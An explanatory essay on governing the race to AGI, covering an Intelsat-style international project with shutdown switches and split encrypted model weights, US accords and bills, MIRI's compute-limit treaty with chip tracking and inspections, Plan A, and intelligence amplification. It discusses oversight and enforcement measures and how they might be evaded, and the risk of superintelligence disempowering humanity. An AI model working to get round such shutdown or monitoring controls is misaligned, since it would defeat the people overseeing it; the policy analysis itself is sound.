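In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) defends an arrangement closer to the present one. Companies would build AGI under government regulation, people and governments everywhere could buy shares, and the host country would promise not to seize the business. He points out that an American state project would exclude the 95.8 per cent of the world's population who live elsewhere. He compares how equally the two arrangements would spread ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. Share ownership worldwide scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project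 that belonged equally to all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96.

Foreign shareholders would also have something to lose if their governments sabotaged the company. But the people who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 got almost no control over the company, so a country that invested in it would get a share of the profits and very little influence over safety.

### Sharing control among countries

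Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how a dominant country once agreed to share an important technology. In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it preferred a joint one, mainly to win support abroad during the Cold War. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and paid other firms to build the satellites.

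The United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes in Intelsat, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so it had to persuade some European members. Intelsat covered every continent by 1969. A new agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent, and COMSAT began to hand over management.

The plan for AGI copies much of this. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because they already share intelligence or because chip production depends on them. The United States could decide everyday matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

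The second of those conditions matters because the American share of the vote could rise to just over two-thirds. Private investors could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares, but their shares would carry no votes. If investors bought them all and only the other 77 per cent counted, the United States would have 52/77 of the vote, or 68 per cent. Only the need for five other founders to agree would then stop it from deciding everything.

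Rules on paper would not prevent the American government from seizing the project once it had succeeded, so the plan adds physical safeguards:

- Half the computing power would be outside the United States.
- The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.
- The project would encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could unlock it without the consent of two-thirds of them.

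The last safeguard protects a stored model better than a running one, because a computer has to decrypt the model to run it. Forethought also doubts that the United States would accept the switches and suggests that each country could instead have the means to destroy its own chips.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty that would restrict AI development outside the project. Members could use more than 10^27 calculations to train a model only if the project approved the training and checked that the model could not automate much of AI research. Other countries that kept to the limit would receive a share of the profits and access to the project's models. China could join, but not as a founder.

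China's response is the plan's biggest uncertainty. In the 1960s the Europeans lacked the satellite technology to compete, and the Soviet rival to Intelsat stayed small. China already has models within months of the best, and might not accept an American majority in return for a share of the profits. The draft treaty would replace its interim arrangements within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first, but the project might have built superintelligence by then. If China refused to join, the monopoly would cover only part of the world and the race would continue.

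The project would also speed up AI, since it would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The plan's author would accept earlier AGI in return for a lead long enough to stop and start as needed. This is a gamble, because AI would speed up first, and any later pause would depend on decisions nobody had yet made. The author has since become more doubtful about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

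### Would governments do it well?

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* quotes Sam Altman's view that governments will probably "out-resource any private company" once they take superhuman AI seriously. It also warns that governments might botch the work because they did not see the risks.

The Manhattan Project offers limited reassurance. Its scientists considered whether a test could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely unlikely. A more formal analysis came only after the tests. Shulman and Armstrong point out that, because the estimated risk was so low, the episode does not show whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a global catastrophe.

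The atomic bomb project is also a poor model for a technology that mostly serves ordinary customers. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. A government project would have to recruit researchers who can earn far more elsewhere, and keep making good decisions as AI changed faster than officials could write rules. Bostrom thinks the outcome would then depend heavily on the judgement of a few people in important positions. That would also be true of a company, but a company's leaders at least answer to a government, and nobody oversees a government in the same way.

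Some people still prefer public ownership on principle. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs. The current American government shows little interest in taking over the companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the government's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

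### What states had done by December 2026

In August 2025 Bostrom wrote that no national government or international organisation was publicly known to run a frontier AGI project. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission to apply AI to scientific research using government data and supercomputers. His order compared the mission's ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but it is not a project to build superintelligence. The main steps states took in 2026 concerned oversight of companies.

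The White House accord that six American companies signed in September relies on self-regulation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, later agreed deadlines with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company promised to form a safety monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by the end of January 2027. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

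Congress has stronger proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Could limit how fast capabilities grow |
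| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Would require approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Would set no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to controlling the race. It would let officials require human oversight of AI research, and so in effect ban fully automated research. It would also make developers liable when their models harm other people through unintended actions. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of it would take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would take effect in July 2028, five months before the date by which Jack Clark thinks AI will probably be able to build its own successor.

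None of the three bills is law, and the record so far is discouraging. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have no Republican sponsors.

International agreements are further from controlling AI development. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not sign, and neither did Google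 or Meta.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His request gave inspectors no right to enter data centres.

A year may be too long if AI starts to improve itself quickly. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a plan for that case. Once AI crossed preset thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. Forethought thinks this might be feasible if governments could agree fast enough, but is unsure how anyone would enforce the treaties.

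## Should building wait, perhaps until people are smarter?

Forethought's emergency plan would pause frontier AI for a month. Others want a halt of years or decades, because they doubt that anyone can make a superintelligence safe sooner. Some of them would use the time for intelligence amplification (making people more intelligent, by biological or other means) before trying to build a friendly AI.

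### The case for a halt

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding would cause human extinction. MIRI, which once planned to build the first friendly AI itself, has drafted a treaty to prevent this.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks. The case for the treaty therefore does not depend on the book's near-certainty. The 10 per cent figure comes from expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 per cent gave at least that chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most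 gave a lower chance, so the case is weaker for anyone who trusts the majority.

Scher and colleagues also think a halt has to be worldwide. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### What the treaty would ban

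Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the treaty limits the number of calculations used in training.

| Calculations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Inspectors must approve the training, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

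The upper limit on training is a thousandth of the one in Forethought's draft treaty. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, was trained with about three times as many calculations as this limit allows. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 calculations.

To enforce the limits, governments would track the chips. Within 120 days, the owner of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to place it in a registered data centre. Sixteen H100s take about a week to do 10^22 calculations and two years to do 10^24, so breaking the ban with a small unregistered cluster would be impractical.

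Inspectors would visit the registered sites, install cameras, measure power use and rerun some jobs to check that the owners had described them honestly. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables between chips could prevent training but still allow finished models to run. Governments would also track new chips from the factory. This looks feasible because TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.

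The treaty also restricts research, because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After a little more than four years at that rate, a model that would have taken 16 chips two years to train would take them a week. The restrictions cover research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to train a model across many small clusters. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

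The United States and China would run the system together, each with a veto. If sanctions failed to stop a forbidden project, members could sabotage it or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre, even in a country that had never signed the agreement.

Scher and colleagues do not specify the exact conditions for ending the halt. They suggest that alignment researchers should first have years of success and broad agreement that their methods work for superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. This might take decades. It might never happen if Christiano is right that researchers learn most from systems that are close to dangerous, because the halt would stop anyone from building those systems.

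### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced an American ban on 3 September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

The official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists these main provisions:

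- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence;
- a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal department has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models;
- up to 20 years in prison for people who break the law, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies;
- a policy of seeking international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

The ban would also cover AGI, because it defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. If Brockman was right about Astra, the ban might already apply to it. A court would have to decide what counts as a broad range of tasks, a question that MIRI's numerical limits avoid.

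Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. It has not become law and is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. British lawmakers have also pushed for a ban, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere. If Scher and colleagues are right about how quickly rivals would catch up, the international agreements matter more than the prison terms.

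### Plan A

The AI Futures Project proposed a slower race in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors call this course Plan A and offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The two countries pause frontier research while they set up a system of monitoring.
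2. Companies in several countries then make AI more capable, slowly and under joint regulation.
3. They publish their research, so that outsiders can judge the dangers and nobody gains much from a secret discovery.
4. Governments limit the growth in chips and robots.
5. Researchers spend years working with AI of about human ability, and use it to help solve alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence.

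Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios that development would then take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (*First look*, 2026).

Plan A is much less restrictive than MIRI's treaty. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* reports that chips and robots could still quadruple each year, and that by 2032 the United States could have the equivalent of 5 billion H100s. That is about 125 times the forecast for the whole world at the end of 2026.

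The two proposals differ because their authors disagree about whether AI can help with alignment research. The AI Futures Project expects any agreement to break down eventually, and wants alignment research to be well ahead of AI's capabilities by then. Scher and colleagues doubt that early AGI could be trusted to do the research, or that it would solve the problem quickly even if it could be trusted. The AI Futures Project takes their position seriously. Its scenario includes a stricter alternative, Plan S, that might last more than 25 years, and one author says it might be better than Plan A.

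Critics doubt that countries could agree on how to run Plan A. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor computing power but gives no procedures for deciding what to allow. The review of the plan predicts that the limits on robots and chips will be the hardest part to negotiate, because no one way of dividing them between countries stands out as fair.

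### Could anyone enforce it?

Large training projects are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips by its size and electricity use, and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Ideas are even harder to police. Scher and colleagues accept that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. They propose having inspectors interview experts and track where they work, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. This might work for the roughly 5,000 researchers at the leading companies, but it would work less well for the 70,000 or so people who attend the main AI conferences, or the millions with basic technical skills. A single unknown group could defeat the treaty by finding the brain-like method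 Byrnes expects.

Readers of *AI 2040* argued about whether publishing research would make this worse. One wanted to punish researchers who spread new methods, because free sharing has driven so much of AI's progress. One of the plan's co-authors replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another participant asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials shared a very efficient method with each other but kept it from everyone else. Each government could then run a superintelligence without the other knowing.

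Officials might also fail to recognise a dangerous discovery. One reader imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about making its chatbot smoother to use. In this scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and competitors copy the method before officials work out that it also makes AI more intelligent. The reader would rather have governments control chips and factories, which are physical objects.

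Even if two governments feared AI and agreed on a safe limit, each might be tempted to cheat, because it could gain an advantage by secretly going slightly beyond the limit. A supporter of a strict halt answered that spies would probably discover a secret project, and that countries so worried about AI would then bomb it. But if its spies were wrong, a government might bomb a harmless data centre.

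Enforcement has become harder since MIRI wrote the treaty. In a version published in July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still claim that the treaty would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". But it focuses on training because, in August 2025, running existing models seemed unlikely to bring superintelligence much closer. A year later, models were doing part of Anthropic's research with little supervision. Inspectors would now also need to know what the models were working on, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive controls.

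Those controls could enforce a treaty, but a dictatorship could also use them. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the present course is worse, because if a private company succeeded in controlling a superintelligence, one to ten people might hold all that power.

### What would people give up?

A halt would delay whatever good more capable AI could do. Reason's *AI relies on data centers* (2026) makes this objection to Sanders's earlier proposal for a moratorium on new data centres. It argues that AI companies earn money by offering customers something worth more than its price, so ordinary people lose when governments hold the companies back. This is a good reason to value AI products, but their price does not include the risk to people who never bought them.

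Defenders of a halt reply that specialised AI could continue. AlphaFold, for example, has helped medical research, though all it can do is predict the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold uses neural networks, and a strict ban on AI research ten years ago might have prevented it too.

Plan A would give up less. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that its members were "not exactly de-growthers". In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that the world economy could still double every year during the slowdown.

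About 60 million people die each year. If a friendly superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, a stricter halt that delayed it by ten years would mean about 300 million deaths it could have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by almost 4 percentage points to save as many lives. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and thinks ten years of research would halve it should accept the delay, but someone who puts it at 1 per cent should not, unless they also count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

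### What happens when the halt ends?

Halting AI development could make the later race faster. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year for ten years while nobody trained larger models, the first company to resume would have about 1,000 times as much computing power as before the halt. AI might then improve in one large jump, leaving researchers no time to study the stages in between.

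The treaty would reduce this danger by limiting chip production to replacements and modest growth, and by restricting research on chips and algorithms. One reader of *AI 2040* proposed also destroying the most advanced chip factories, along with the machines needed to build new ones. If the agreement collapsed, rebuilding the industry might take 10 to 20 years, during which countries could negotiate again.

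One Plan A author replied that a secret project would then matter more. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be unimportant in a world with billions of chips, but could give its owner a large advantage in a world with hardly any. The reader pointed out that chips tend to fail after about five years, and that the owner could not buy replacements.

A halt that eventually fails could still be worthwhile, depending on what people do with the time. They could work on alignment theory, improve relations between the great powers or develop brain emulation. Some think people should first make themselves better at solving the problem.

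### Are people intelligent enough to build a friendly AI?

In 2011, Wei Dai thought people were barely able to build even an unfriendly superintelligence. He argued that below some level of intelligence, they would have almost no chance of building a friendly one. He also expected the risk of building an unfriendly AI by accident to be highest at intermediate levels of intelligence, because people of low ability cannot build a powerful AI at all and extremely able people might build one safely. He therefore suggested trying to delay AI while investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann.

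A critic replied to Dai that knowledge accumulates. Dai answered that he had a limit of about 100 years in mind, and that some societies might invent windmills but never space shuttles, because their members could not learn the necessary mathematics. The critic thought that even these societies would build shuttles if they lasted long enough, though much more slowly.

The argument is therefore mainly about speed. If AI companies keep racing, smarter researchers might be the only ones fast enough to solve the problem. A long halt would give smarter researchers time to appear, but it would also give ordinary researchers time to accumulate knowledge, so they might need less help.

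### The 747 and the bird

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky compared designing an AI to designing a Boeing 747, and improving a human brain to enlarging a living bird to the size and speed of a 747 without killing it. He argued that if AI is easier to build, somebody will finish it while everyone else is still waiting for smarter people. He concluded that "the wait could be fatal", but said he was not strongly confident that friendly AI was easier or safer than human enhancement.

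Building more capable AI does appear to have been easier than making people smarter. AI has improved enormously since 2008, while nobody has made people much more intelligent. But Yudkowsky's argument against waiting assumed that the builders of dangerous AI would carry on while others waited. If a treaty could stop them, waiting would no longer be fatal, and he now supports both a halt and work on making adults more intelligent.

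Luke Muehlhauser weighed five possible effects of amplification in 2013.

| Possible effect | Muehlhauser's view |
|---|---|
| It provides researchers with IQs above 200, without whom friendly AI is impossible | Doubtful. People with IQs of 130 to 170 could probably succeed in 50 to 150 years if there were no race |
| Friendly AI researchers keep the technology secret and gain an advantage | Very hard, unless the method is so dangerous that only devoted people use it |
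| Everyone uses it, which speeds up the economy and science | Probably harmful, and one of the two most important considerations |
| People become more rational and better at philosophy, so more of them see the danger | Not convinced the effect would be large |
| Understanding matters more in AI development, compared with hardware and accumulated knowledge | Probably true, but too small an effect to change the outcome |

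His other main worry was that researchers might lack philosophical skill, which a higher IQ might not provide. The third effect counts as harmful because he leaned at the time towards Yudkowsky's view that slower growth favours friendly AI. That objection would be weaker during a halt, because people could not use faster growth to build larger AI models unless they cheated.

One of Muehlhauser's readers thought he had asked the wrong question. Even if ordinary people could build a friendly AI, they might also build an unfriendly one and believe it was friendly. A smarter team might be more likely to get it right the first time, which matters if the first mistake is fatal.

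### How long would amplification take?

Embryo selection offers modest gains. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can have several embryos tested and choose the one with the highest predicted intelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that the test explains 10 per cent of the variation in IQ:

1. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.1, or 4.7 points, across the population.
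2. Embryos from the same parents vary less. Dividing by √2 gives 3.4 points.
3. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is about 5 points.

With 100 embryos, the gain would still be only about 8 points, but Dai had in mind people with IQs of 180, 80 points above average.

Gene editing could in principle do more, because it would not be limited to the combinations of genes that two parents produce. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a researcher who co-wrote a proposal to raise adults' intelligence by editing genes in their brains now calls it "very overly optimistic". The proposal would need major advances in editing genes and in delivering the edits to brain cells. The researcher thinks editing genes before birth is much easier and quite likely to work within a couple of decades.

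Brain–computer interfaces would also avoid the wait for children to grow up. One reader suggested that devices from companies such as Neuralink and Merge Labs might eventually add 45 to 60 IQ points, perhaps by connecting the brain to an AI that behaved like extra neurons. One Plan A author did not expect gains that large, and the reader could not point to a working device.

The methods that look most feasible are therefore the slowest. A child born in 2027 would turn 25 in 2052 and might then start a research career. If editing before birth became possible in 2046, the first researchers to benefit would start in the early 2070s. In Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040, when the child born in 2027 would be 13. AI could speed up the laboratory work, but the children would still have to grow up. Only a halt as long as the one in Plan S or MIRI's treaty would leave enough time.

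Making a whole society smarter would take even longer. One Plan A author thought it very unlikely that the average person would gain 45 IQ points within 60 years, even if a strict global ban on AI lasted a century, because most people would first have to accept the enhancement technology.

### Would smarter people be more careful?

Smarter people might build dangerous AI sooner. The same author pointed out that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI already have very high IQs, and worried that a generation of enhanced children might race to superintelligence faster. Early brain implants might also make some users slightly insane but still able to work on AI at home.

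Dai expected the opposite. He thought very intelligent people would see the danger more clearly and find friendly AI less difficult relative to unfriendly AI, so they would be less tempted to cut corners. A supporter of amplification added that if everyone's IQ were 45 points lower, nobody would understand the danger, so people with IQs 45 points higher might see solutions that nobody can see today.

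The AI companies' record is evidence against Dai's view. Their founders were clever and saw the danger early, but they built the technology anyway because they expected someone else to build it first if they didn't. Greater intelligence would not remove that reason. A halt might remove it for as long as the halt held, but smarter researchers would need fewer chips and colleagues to break it.
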